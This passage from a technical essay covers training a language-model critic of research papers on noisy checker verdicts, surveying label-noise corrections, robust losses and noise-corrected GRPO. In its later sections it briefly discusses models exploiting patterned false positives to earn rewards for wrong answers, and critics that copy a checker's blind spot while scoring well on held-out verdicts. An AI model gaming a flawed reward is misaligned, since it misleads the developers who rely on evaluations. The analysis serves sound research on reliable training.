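More recent theory explains the difficulty. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses known results to argue that estimating this probability at a single point is hard for any method. In the worst case, the error shrinks only as n^(−s/(2s + d)), where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and s a measure of how smoothly the probability varies. With d = 20 and s = 2, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data,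 compared with four times as much for a simple average. The paper is about estimating T, but reweighting depends on the same probability at every training item.

### Losses that need no error rates

Another family of methods doesn't require α, β or an estimate of η̃. It uses a loss for which random errors change only the scale, on average. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) defines a loss as symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to a constant C, whatever the critic predicts. With two labels, the condition is ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ = C.

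If every label is wrong with probability r, a critic's average loss on the verdicts is (1 − r) times its true loss plus r times the loss on the opposite label. For a symmetric loss, this equals

rC + (1 − 2r) × (true loss).

The first term is the same for every critic, so as long as r is below 1/2, the critic with the lowest loss on the verdicts also has the lowest true loss. We can therefore identify that critic without knowing the exact value of r.

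The logarithmic loss is not symmetric, because the sum of its values for the two labels changes with the critic's probability. The sum is 1.39 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.62 at 0.01. Mean absolute error (MAE) is, up to a constant factor, 1 minus the probability that the critic gives to the recorded label. Its two values therefore always add up to 1, which makes it symmetric. MAE avoids Long and Servedio's result because it is not convex in the critic's score. According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026), the only loss that is both convex and symmetric, under mild conditions, is the "unhinged" loss, which is a straight line. This loss has no lower limit, so it needs some extra control on the size of the scores.

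The exact guarantee covers only symmetric noise. When α and β differ, a critic that minimises MAE gives a probability of 1 to every item with η̃ above 1/2 and 0 to the rest. In the three-group example, it makes the same 156 mistakes as the uncorrected critic. It also loses the ranking within each group, which matters to an editor who can recheck only 50 results.

Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to unequal rates, but only if some critic can reach a true loss of zero, meaning that each item's features determine whether it has a flaw. In that case η̃ is always 0.30 or 0.90, and the threshold of 1/2 separates the two groups. They prove a similar result for error rates that vary from item to item, provided each rate is below 1/2. This covers more than class-conditional noise, but it excludes blind spots where the checker is usually wrong.

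In the experiments, the logarithmic loss and MAE both scored 88.1% on film reviews with correct labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, the logarithmic loss fell to 64.7% and MAE to 73.5%. On a large set of news articles with correct labels, MAE scored 87.3% and the logarithmic loss scored 91.3%.

MAE can also be slow to train. It pushes the score by p(1 − p) in either direction, so a flag on an item with p = 0.01 pushes the score by only about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the logarithmic loss. This protects the critic from false flags, but a critic that starts out confidently wrong hardly learns.

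Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu proposed generalized cross-entropy in 2018 as a compromise. If p is now the probability that the critic gives to the recorded label, the loss is

(1 − p^q)/q,

where q is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the q of forward correction. At q = 1 the loss is MAE, and as q approaches 0 it becomes the logarithmic loss. With q = 0.5, a flag on an item with a flaw probability of 0.01 has a push of 0.10. The loss is no longer symmetric for q below 1, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) describes a related remedy for slow learning, which is to take a weighted average of a robust loss and the logarithmic loss.

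### How the methods compare

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared robust losses in 2026, using standard image benchmarks and averaging over three runs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, MAE reached only 16.7% even with correct labels, compared with 77.3% for the logarithmic loss. When 40% of the labels were randomly wrong, the logarithmic loss scored 47.8% and generalized cross-entropy 56.4%. The best result, 65.9%, came from the authors' own α-MAE, which mixes MAE with the unhinged loss. (Its α is a tuning parameter, not the false-positive rate.)

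The order changed when the errors were unevenly distributed. With 40% asymmetric noise on the same benchmark, the logarithmic loss scored 45.5%, ahead of generalized cross-entropy (40.2%) and α-MAE (42.0%). Changing only the schedule for lowering the learning rate during training raised α-MAE to 65.0% and the logarithmic loss to 49.1%. A ranking that depends so heavily on one training choice is a weak guide to which loss would suit a critic of research papers. Mechanical checkers are also likely to have unequal error rates, and the robust losses did worst in that case under the first schedule.

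The 2026 comparison did not include loss correction or reweighting, but in 2016 Patrini and colleagues compared loss correction with three robust losses on film reviews. With 5% and 40% of labels flipped, two of the robust losses (unhinged and sigmoid) scored about 73% on the simple network, well above the uncorrected loss but below both forward and backward correction with known flip rates. The third, the Savage loss, scored 58.3%, hardly better than no correction. With estimated rates, forward correction only matched the two better robust losses, while backward correction still did better than them, at 77.0%.

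*Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (Kye, Choi and colleagues, 2021) tested methods that use a small set of correct labels alongside the noisy ones. On a ten-category image task with 20% symmetric noise, three methods that reweight or filter examples scored between 88.3% and 90.0%, and one that estimates T from the correct labels scored 89.7%, so the choice between these approaches made little difference at that noise level. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) found that the leading systems of the time combined several techniques, and that robust losses were not competitive by themselves.

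These results favor forward correction when the developer has good estimates of α and β. But most of the evidence comes from artificial noise, which satisfies the class-conditional assumption by design. Patrini and colleagues also tested both corrections on a million clothing photographs whose labels came from web pages. They estimated T from 50,000 photographs with checked labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, and backward correction raised it to 69.1%.

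Kye and colleagues describe the errors in this data set as instance-dependent, which may be why a single matrix helped so little. They still reported state-of-the-art accuracy on it with a single matrix, which they re-estimated from correct labels throughout training while also relabelling suspect items. In Patrini and colleagues' experiments, the 50,000 checked labels were more useful as training data than for estimating T. A network trained only on the checked labels scored 75.2%, and one trained first on the million noisy labels with forward correction and then on the checked labels scored 80.4%.

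## Random checker errors when the verdict is a reward

The corrections described so far adjust a loss that compares the critic's probability with a label, but a critic trained by reinforcement learning has no such loss. It produces a verdict or a criticism, and gets a reward if the verdict matches the checker's or the checker confirms the criticism. Random checker errors shrink the average update without changing its direction when the reward is for confirmed criticisms, but can also change its direction when the reward is for agreement.

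### Policy gradients and GRPO

A language model gives each possible output y to an input x a probability π(y | x). Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters to raise its average reward. The direction that raises it fastest is the policy gradient,

∇E[r] = E[r ∇log π(y | x)],

where ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make y more likely. In practice, the developer samples some outputs and weights each one's push by its reward.

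Making one output more likely makes the others less likely, so the gradients of the log probabilities average to zero over the model's output distribution. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. It can also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, which is why most methods subtract a baseline.

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of the group of outputs for the same input. With the division by the group's standard deviation, each output gets the weight

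A = (r − group mean)/(group standard deviation),

called its advantage. In the earlier example of eight criticisms, one of them rewarded, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, which gives the advantages of +2.65 and −0.38.

Most versions of GRPO also use clipping, which limits how far one update can change an output's probability, and a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one it started from. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) also study Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

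### Rewards for confirmed criticisms

Let r* be 1 if a criticism points to a real flaw and 0 if it does not, and let r̃ be the reward that the checker gives. The reward error rates are ρ₀, the chance that a wrong output earns a reward, and ρ₁, the chance that a right output earns none. If errors depend only on r*, a wrong output earns ρ₀ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ₁, so

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)r*.

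Suppose each criticism states that one reported result is inconsistent, and the checker confirms it by flagging that result. Then ρ₀ is α and ρ₁ is β. In the running example, a baseless criticism receives an average reward of 0.30 and a correct one receives 0.90.

When we put this average into the policy gradient, the constant ρ₀ drops out like any other baseline, leaving J times the gradient that true rewards would give. The expected update points in the same direction as that gradient and is 0.60 times as long.

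A false flag on a paper without flaws can still give a baseless criticism an advantage of +2.65. If false flags are random, every kind of baseless criticism gets this advantage equally often, and the effects cancel over many papers. They don't cancel if some kinds of criticism trigger false flags more often than others.

The constant also drops out only if the checker scores every possible output. Suppose the critic can decline to criticise and receive a reward of 0. With a perfect checker, a baseless criticism also earns 0, so the critic gains nothing by making one. With the noisy checker, it earns 0.30 on average, and training pushes the critic to object to everything. A fixed penalty for each criticism would prevent this, but the right penalty depends on the error rates. With a perfect checker, a penalty of 0.50 makes a criticism worthwhile only when a flaw is more likely than not. With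 the noisy checker, the same effect requires a penalty of 0.60.

### Two corrections

Wang, Liu and Li applied label noise methods to rewards early on, in 2020. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the 2020 work described reward errors with a matrix like T and derived an unbiased substitute reward for Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action. Cai and colleagues adapt the idea to language models trained with RLVR and propose two corrections.

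Their backward correction solves the equation above for r*. It replaces each reward with

(r̃ − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁),

which equals the true reward on average. The division by J increases the variance of the rewards by a factor of 1/J², as it did for the corrected loss.

The forward correction of Cai and colleagues shares a name with the method of Patrini and colleagues but works differently. It gives an output the weight ρ₁ if the checker rewards it and ρ₁ − 1 otherwise. The average weight is then zero for right outputs and −J for wrong ones. Making wrong outputs less likely makes right ones more likely, and Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is again J times the true gradient. The method requires only ρ₁, which they estimate during training with the help of a second model.

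The table shows the weight that each method gives an output in the running example, before any baseline.

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Average if right | Average if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Backward | 1.17 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Forward | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.60 |

### Why standardisation cancels the correction

Both corrections multiply the reward by one constant and add another. Standard GRPO removes the added constant when it subtracts the group mean, and removes the multiplier when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

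In the earlier example of eight criticisms, one of them confirmed, backward correction changes the rewards from 1 and 0 to 1.17 and −0.50. The mean falls to −0.29 and the standard deviation rises to 0.55. The confirmed criticism still has a standardized reward of (1.17 + 0.29)/0.55, or +2.65, and the others still have −0.38. Any affine correction with a positive multiplier leaves the standardized values of a two-valued reward unchanged.

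Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each output's gradient by the corrected value itself. They replace the group's standard deviation with a scale that is fixed or changes slowly, if they use one at all. For backward correction, they subtract the average corrected value of the other outputs in the group. For forward correction, they subtract nothing.

El Mansouri and colleagues found the same cancellation and propose two ways to avoid it. The first is to apply backward correction within Dr. GRPO. The second is to keep GRPO but divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have had. They calculate this estimate by subtracting the variance that the noise added from the variance of the corrected rewards, then taking the square root.

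Their GRPO experiments include a version that corrects the rewards and then standardises them as usual, which should train exactly as if there were no correction. With ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0.1, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with this version, 77.9% with the full correction and 78.4% with true rewards.

They repeated the comparison using a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, instead of artificial errors. The figures were 76.5% without correction, 72.8% with the ineffective correction and 79.1% with the full one. The paper takes the drop to 72.8% as confirmation that correcting the mean is not enough, but by its own algebra the first two figures should agree. The 3.7-point gap more likely reflects variation between runs, and it is larger than the 2.7 points that the full correction gained.

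### Is the correction more than a new learning rate?

The weights in the table give a reason to doubt that anyone needs to know ρ₀ and ρ₁. In every row, right outputs have a higher average weight than wrong ones, by 0.60, 1.00 and 0.60. Forward correction only shifts the weights by a constant, which doesn't affect the expected gradient. Backward correction also widens the gap, but a higher learning rate would have the same effect.

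Cai and colleagues concede part of this when they write that the learning rate can absorb the factor J. They reply that practical training involves more than the expected gradient. The KL penalty does not shrink with the reward signal, so rescaling the reward changes the balance between the two. With small batches and clipping, even an added constant can change which outputs get a positive weight and how large an update is. They also show that both corrections alter the size of the gradient and the spread of advantages during training.

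These effects are real, but they do not show that the correction works by removing noise, because rescaling the reward for any other reason would also change the gradient's size. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so scaling up the reward barely lengthens the step. It mainly weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward, which a developer can do directly.

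The corrected and uncorrected runs also differ in more than their rewards. The uncorrected runs use ordinary GRPO, while the corrected runs skip the division by the group's standard deviation. The forward version also learns from groups in which all outputs earn the same reward, whereas GRPO ignores those groups. A better control would make the same changes to the uncorrected run and then tune its learning rate and KL penalty.

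Another result supports the objection. Cai and colleagues set the true rates to ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, then tested the corrections with wrong values. Forward correction performed about equally well for assumed values of ρ₁ between 0.1 and 0.3. Backward correction still performed well when the assumed rates were too low but got worse when they were too high. If the benefit came from accurate rates, errors in either direction should reduce it.

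The objection is weaker against the GRPO version of El Mansouri and colleagues. They prove that random errors shrink the GRPO gradient for each question by

J × (standard deviation of the true rewards)/(standard deviation of the noisy rewards).

In the running example, this factor is 0.61 for an input the model gets right half the time and 0.28 for one it gets right 5% of the time. Noise therefore removes a larger share of hard inputs' influence on training. The update for each input still has the right direction, but the sum over all inputs can change direction. Dividing by the true standard deviation would correct this, but no single learning rate can.

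Under Dr. GRPO, the factor is J for every input, so the objection applies in full. Yet some of the largest reported gains come from Dr. GRPO. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 59.8% without correction, 71.0% with it, and 65.7% with true rewards. An unbiased correction can at best match true rewards in expectation. The paper suggests that the correction also acts as regularisation, and chance may have contributed.

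The gains are smaller with natural errors. Cai and colleagues trained four models on mathematics with a rule-based checker, which often rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form. Forward correction raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with training on the uncorrected checker. The smaller Qwen model, for example, rose from 31.6% to 33.7%.

### Rewards for agreement with the checker

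These papers study models that answer questions, and their algebra does not directly cover a critic rewarded for agreeing with a checker. The derivation below uses the same tools but does not come from these papers, and none of their experiments test it.

The difficulty is that the reward error rates depend on the critic's own verdict. When the critic calls an item flawed, it is wrong if the item is sound, and it then earns a reward only if the checker raises a false flag. So ρ₀ is α and ρ₁ is β. When the critic calls an item sound, it is wrong if the item has a flaw, and it then earns a reward only if the checker misses the flaw. Now ρ₀ is β and ρ₁ is α. The average rewards are

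α + Jr* for the verdict "flawed"
β + Jr* for the verdict "sound".

If α equals β, the constant is the same for both verdicts and drops out as before. Otherwise, the difference α − β acts as a bonus for calling an item flawed, which is 0.20 in the running example. This bonus changes the gradient's direction, and more data does not remove it.

Suppose an item has a flaw with probability η. Calling it flawed earns an average reward of η̃, and calling it sound earns 1 − η̃. The critic does better by calling the item flawed when η̃ exceeds 1/2, that is, when η exceeds 1/3. A classifier trained on the checker's labels has the same shifted threshold.

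A critic that outputs "flawed" with probability p gets an average reward of p if the checker flags the item and 1 − p if it does not. This average equals 1 minus the mean absolute error (MAE), so without the division by the standard deviation, training the critic to agree with the checker has exactly the same objective as training a classifier with MAE. It leads to the same mistakes and the same loss of ranking.

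To correct the reward, the developer applies backward correction with the error rates that belong to each verdict:

(r̃ − α)/J for "flawed"
(r̃ − β)/J for "sound".

If the checker flags the item, the corrected reward is 1.17 for "flawed" and −0.17 for "sound", a gap of +1.33 in favour of "flawed". If it does not, the corrected reward is −0.50 for "flawed" and 1.50 for "sound", a gap of −2.0. Without the correction, the gaps are +1 and −1. The four corrected rewards equal the weights in the backward-corrected loss.

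The critic's two options now have equal expected reward when 1.33η̃ = 2.0(1 − η̃), which gives η̃ = 0.60 and η = 0.50. The average gap between them is 2η − 1 for any item, the same as with true labels. The correction here changes the relative weight of flagged and unflagged items, so it does more than rescale the learning rate.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this benefit too. All the outputs in a group are scored against the same checker verdict, because they concern the same item, so the corrected reward takes only two values. If six of eight outputs say "flawed", standardisation makes the reward gap between the two verdicts 2.31, whether or not the checker flagged the item. The difference between 1.33 and 2.0 disappears, and the threshold returns to 1/3.

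Dr. GRPO preserves the correction, as does a standard deviation calculated over the whole batch. El Mansouri and colleagues' estimate of the true standard deviation would not be reliable here, because it assumes that errors are independent across the outputs in a group.

A developer who does not know α and β could instead give flagged and unflagged items equal total weight. The critic would then use the threshold that minimises balanced error, which is η = 0.20 in the running example.

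### The sign of J

If random errors leave the expected gradient pointing the right way, a model should reach the same result more slowly. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out the consequences for GRPO. They treat groups as very large and updates as very small, which turns training into a smooth flow. Let w be the probability that the model gives a wrong output to one particular input. In the simplest case, with one kind of right output and one kind of wrong output, w changes at the rate

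−k (J/σ) w²(1 − w)²,

where k is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, w falls towards 0. If J is zero, w has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, w rises towards 1. The formula also implies that a model that never gives a right output cannot start to learn, however good the checker is.

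They tested this on Python programming problems with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. They flipped the test results at random with fixed probabilities and trained for two passes over 10,239 problems, without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems. The accuracies after training are averages over five runs.

| J | ρ₀ | ρ₁ | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
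| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The results change direction at J = 0, as the formula predicts. A checker only slightly worse than chance almost destroyed the model's ability, so the sign of J is the first thing to establish about any checker.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which even random rewards (J = 0) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. Clipping may amplify behaviors the model already has, or the model may have been trained on the benchmark. Either way, improvement in such a model is weak evidence that its rewards were informative. This also applies to the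 correction experiments of Cai and colleagues, which include two models from the same family.

The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite the final stage of training as evidence for this, but their formula implies the opposite for that stage. With training time t, the share of wrong outputs eventually falls as 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only as 1/t if there are some.

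The early stage explains the result better. When the model is right only 12.8% of the time and ρ₁ is 0.70, few outputs earn a reward, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the rare successes. When ρ₀ is 0.70 instead, most outputs earn a reward and σ is more than twice as large. Under the formula, learning is therefore 2.3 times as fast with false negatives as with false positives. For the groups of eight used in the experiment, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 1.25.

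The order reverses once the model is right more than half the time, and false negatives then do more damage than false positives. This may explain a conflicting result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026), which trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics problems with artificial checker errors and found that false negatives did more damage. Small models already do well on such problems. A model of similar size reached 74% with true rewards in El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on the same data set.

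### Slower learning or a lower endpoint

Rad and colleagues summarise their theory for positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise affects how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. In their experiment, however, accuracy at the end of training rose with J, from about 15% at J = 0.3 to 20.8% with true rewards. They note that 1,410 updates are too few to show where the curves would eventually settle.

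When the training budget is fixed, slower learning means a lower final score. Using their formula, we estimate that a model in the running example that starts at 50% right needs about 1.7 times as many updates to reach 90% as it would with true rewards, and about three times as many to reach 99%. If training stops when a model trained on true rewards would have reached 90%, the model trained on noisy rewards has reached about 81%. The delay grows over time because false negatives keep σ high even when nearly every output is right. Rad and colleagues' rule of thumb, that halving J doubles the number of steps, does not account for this growth.

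With a KL penalty, random checker errors can lower the model's endpoint even if training is unlimited. The model stops improving when the reward's push balances the penalty's pull towards the reference model, so a weaker push means a lower endpoint. Rad and colleagues derive this balance point, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors lower it. By their formula, a model that starts at 50% with a KL coefficient of 1 ends close to 100% with true rewards and at 81% with the errors in the running example.

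That coefficient is very high, though. At the 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used, the formula gives an endpoint close to 100% in both cases. At such low values, the balance point is unlikely to explain much of the loss, and limited training is a more plausible cause.

More computing power does not necessarily close the gap. When the compute-supervision study sampled more outputs per question, returns diminished sharply and the loss in accuracy persisted. The study presents this as evidence against the claim that noise affects only the rate of learning. However, the number of outputs per question does not appear in Rad and colleagues' formula for the speed of learning. Sampling more outputs reduces chance variation around the average path, but it does not make up for a smaller J if the number of updates stays the same. The study therefore shows that sampling more outputs is a poor substitute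 for a better checker, but not what longer training would do.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which lowered J to 0.2. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, close to the 75.9% it reached without noise. When they reversed 50%, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing. But a Llama model with eight billion parameters collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4. The formula predicts only slower learning at that noise level, so it leaves out something about how models respond to noise.

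El Mansouri and colleagues' results vary just as widely. Across their models and error rates, uncorrected noise lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs did not use clipping. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the noisy result by about 6 points, so part of the loss may come from the training method.

The harm also depends on whether the errors fall on whole groups or on single outputs. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also describe, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

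GRPO's standardisation is a likely reason. If all eight outputs in a group are wrong, reversing every reward leaves the rewards equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. Reversing a single reward gives one wrong output an advantage of +2.65. The resulting updates cancel on average, but they make training more erratic. Groups with equal rewards are common when questions are very hard or very easy.

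When a critic is rewarded for agreement, a checker error affects every output in a group, because they all concern the same item. If the critic is instead rewarded for confirmed criticisms, an error affects only one output when the criticisms in a group target different results. The second critic may therefore be less robust to random errors, although it avoids the bonus of α − β. With either critic, a deterministic checker repeats its mistake each time the same paper comes up in training, so a model that makes several passes over the data can memorise the mistake.

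### Errors that vary with the format of an answer

Random errors can also harm abilities that training did not target. Cai and colleagues trained a Llama model on mathematics with ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, then tested it on school science questions. Without correction, its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With true rewards or either correction, it stayed at about 74%. In theory, a J of 0.7 should only have slowed learning, so either the noise has effects that the theory omits or the uncorrected runs were unstable for other reasons.

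They also tested both corrections on errors that break the class-conditional assumption. The false-positive rate was 0.2 for every answer, but the false-negative rate was 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for answers in a riskier one, such as a decimal. They computed each error from the text of the answer, so the same answer to the same problem always got the same reward.

The untrained Qwen model averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training without correction lowered this to 17.6%, while backward correction raised it to 31.2% and forward correction to 31.9%. (Gupta and Joshi give 20.4% for the uncorrected run, but that figure is not in the current version of the paper.) The corrections used constant error rates but still worked well when the actual rates varied.

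The size of the gain is hard to attribute to the correction alone. J was positive for both formats (0.75 and 0.35), so even the uncorrected run should have improved. Instead it fell below its starting point, which again suggests instability. The corrected runs used a different normalisation, which may have prevented this instability.

The test also leaves out the errors that most worry opponents of the noise model, which are false positives that follow a pattern a model can exploit to earn rewards for wrong answers. False positives in the test were equally likely in every format. Only the false negatives varied with format, and a model could respond to those by writing its answers in the standard format, which does no harm.

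## The second view: systematic errors are learned as if they were the truth

The case for treating checker errors as noise used one α and one β for every item. To drop that assumption, let α(x) be the probability that the checker flags a sound item that looks like x to the critic, and β(x) the probability that it passes a flawed one. The probability of a flag becomes

η̃(x) = α(x) + J(x)η(x), where J(x) = 1 − α(x) − β(x).

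Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive this formula and build their theory on it. It looks like the earlier one, but α(x) and β(x) can now vary systematically with x. If the checker flags one kind of result more often than another, flaws may be more common in that kind, or the checker may err more often on it. The verdicts look the same either way, so a critic that fits them perfectly reproduces the checker's judgments, including its systematic errors.

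### A blind spot for one-tailed tests

In the running example, one of the two checkers misses a random 10% of flaws and flags every sound result in a group that makes up 30% of sound results. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this group consists of one-tailed tests and flaws are equally common in one-tailed and other results.

For one-tailed results, α(x) is 1 and β(x) is 0.10, so J(x) is −0.10 and a flag is slight evidence that the result is sound. This can happen in practice when authors run a one-tailed test but forget to halve the p-value, and so report the number that a two-tailed checker expects. For all other results, α(x) is 0 and J(x) is 0.90. The average α is still 0.30 and the average J 0.60.

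Suppose these rates apply to the three groups used earlier, whose results have a 4%, 40% or 92% chance of a flaw, and that 30% of each group is one-tailed. A critic that fits the verdicts gives the one-tailed results scores of 0.996, 0.96 and 0.908, respectively, and the other results 0.036, 0.36 and 0.828. Every one-tailed result outranks every other result, and among the one-tailed results, those most likely to be flawed score lowest. The table compares this critic with one trained on random errors at the same average rates.

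| | Random errors | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 1,000 results | 156 | 321 |
| Mistakes after correction with average rates | 116 | 321 |
| Flaws among the 50 highest-scoring results | 46 | 2 |
| AUC against the truth | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| AUC against the checker's verdicts | 0.65 | 0.96 |

Both checkers make 260 mistakes. The critic improves on its checker when the errors are random, but does worse than its checker when they come from the blind spot, because it copies all 240 false flags and misses flaws that the checker would have caught by recomputing. A critic that never flagged anything would make only 200 mistakes.

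The last two rows matter most to a developer who tests critics on held-out verdicts. Random errors make a good critic look mediocre on such a test, but systematic errors make a bad critic look excellent, because the held-out verdicts repeat the errors the critic learned from the training data.

More data does not help either, because extra labels only bring the critic closer to η̃. They can even make the critic less accurate. A critic with too few examples to learn to treat one-tailed tests differently from other results would make about 156 mistakes instead of 321.

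### Correction with average rates

Suppose an audit of randomly chosen results correctly finds that α is 0.30 and β is 0.10, and the developer applies backward correction, which in effect changes the labels to 1.17 and −0.50. The average label for an item, which is the target the critic learns, becomes (η̃(x) − α)/J. A sound item should have a target of 0, and its η̃(x) equals α(x), so the remaining bias is

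(α(x) − α)/J.

For a sound one-tailed result, this is (1 − 0.30)/0.60, or 1.17. The uncorrected target was 1, so the correction made it worse. The correction also moves the target for other sound results from the right value, 0, to −0.50. The two biases average to zero over all sound results, as expected from the theory, but every one of those results has the wrong target.

For an item with flaw probability η(x), the same algebra gives a bias of

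[(α(x) − α)(1 − η(x)) − (β(x) − β)η(x)]/J.

The correction helps sound items whose own false-positive rate is close to the average. In the running example, it brings the target closer to 0 when α(x) is between about 0.19 and 0.75. Outside that range, the uncorrected verdicts give a better target. Strong blind spots fall outside it by definition, and so do the items the checker handles well.

In the three-group example, the correction changes none of the critic's verdicts. It raises the cut-off on η̃ from 0.50 to 0.60, but the one-tailed results all score above 0.90. Forward correction also fails. It assumes that flag rates lie between 0.30 and 0.90, so it treats a result with a flag rate of 0.996 as certainly flawed.

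If the developer knew α(x) and β(x) for each item, backward correction would be unbiased again, as Menon and colleagues prove for J(x) above 0. But the developer cannot work out these rates from the verdicts alone. The checker flags 98% of one-tailed results, which could mean that 20% have flaws and the checker is unreliable, or that 98% have flaws and the checker is perfect. Li and colleagues make the general point by splitting an item's transition matrix into two factors, T₁(x)T₂(x). An observer could attribute both factors to the checker, or only T₁(x), counting T₂(x) as part of the truth. Because of this ambiguity, they assume one constant matrix, as most published methods do. The assumption makes the problem solvable, but this doesn't show that it holds for a given checker.

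### Which uneven errors are harmless

Error rates can vary between items without doing this much damage. Menon and colleagues show what survives under two weaker conditions.

Suppose first that α(x) and β(x) are equal for each item, with a common value f(x) below 1/2 that may differ between items. Then

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x))(η(x) − 1/2).

The factor 1 − 2f(x) is positive, so η̃ and η are on the same side of 1/2. A critic that flags items scoring above 1/2 therefore flags the right items in the limit of unlimited data. A critic's excess error (its error rate beyond that of the best possible critic) is at most 1/(1 − 2f_max) times its excess error measured against the checker's verdicts, where f_max is the highest value of f(x). This multiplier is 5 if the checker is wrong 40% of the time on its worst items, and 50 if it is wrong 49% of the time.

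The ranking can still be wrong. An item with a 90% chance of a flaw and an error rate of 0.40 scores 0.58, while one with a 70% chance and no errors scores 0.70. For other thresholds, no single cut-off on the critic's score works for every item. An editor who wants to flag anything with more than a 20% chance of a flaw would need a cut-off of 0.20 where the checker makes no errors and 0.44 where f(x) is 0.40. Class-conditional noise, by contrast, always preserves the ranking but usually shifts the threshold. Balanced error is also no longer a safe measure when the error rate varies between items.

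To see what can reverse a ranking, compare two items x and x′. Menon and colleagues show that the difference in their flag probabilities, η̃(x) − η̃(x′), is

J(x′)(η(x) − η(x′)) + (α(x) − α(x′))(1 − η(x)) + (β(x′) − β(x))η(x).

Under class-conditional noise, only the first term remains. Let x be a one-tailed result with a 4% chance of a flaw and x′ an ordinary result with a 92% chance. The first term is −0.79, which alone would rank them correctly. The second is +0.96 and the third is zero, so the sum is +0.17 and the one-tailed result is wrongly ranked above the ordinary one.

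The ranking survives if errors concentrate on borderline items. Menon and colleagues' condition has three parts. The error rates may depend on an item only through a score that puts items in the same order as η. Neither rate may fall as η approaches 1/2 from either side. The difference β(x) − α(x) must not increase as flaws become more likely, since otherwise a rising rate of missed flaws could cancel the rising rate of real ones. If J(x) is also always positive, sorting by η̃ gives the same order as sorting by η. Menon and colleagues also bound the loss in AUC, and when the error rates are constant, the bound gives the same factor of 1/K as the class-conditional theory.

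Their experiments used this kind of noise. The task was to tell handwritten sixes from sevens. They discarded the images closest to the boundary between the two digits, then flipped labels with a probability that was highest near the boundary. They tested a standard linear method and the Isotron, an algorithm that learns a linear score together with a rising curve from scores to probabilities. With 30% of the labels wrong, the standard method still classified 94.5% of test images correctly, and the Isotron 95.7%. With 45% wrong, the figures were 68.7% and 80.9%.

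Menon and colleagues consider this a reasonable model of human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items. Some checker errors fit it as well. A discrepancy in the third decimal may be rounding or a typing error, and a checker's tolerance is most likely to produce the wrong verdict in such cases. But a human reader can easily judge a clearly labelled one-tailed test, which the checker gets wrong every time. Mechanical checkers fail on cases their rules don't cover, whether or not those cases are hard to judge.

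### When a critic learns a blind spot

A critic can learn the checker's blind spot only if its input carries information about the feature that causes the errors. Let Z be the critic's input. If the feature is independent of Z given the true label, the average α and β are the same for every value of Z, so the errors are class-conditional for that critic.

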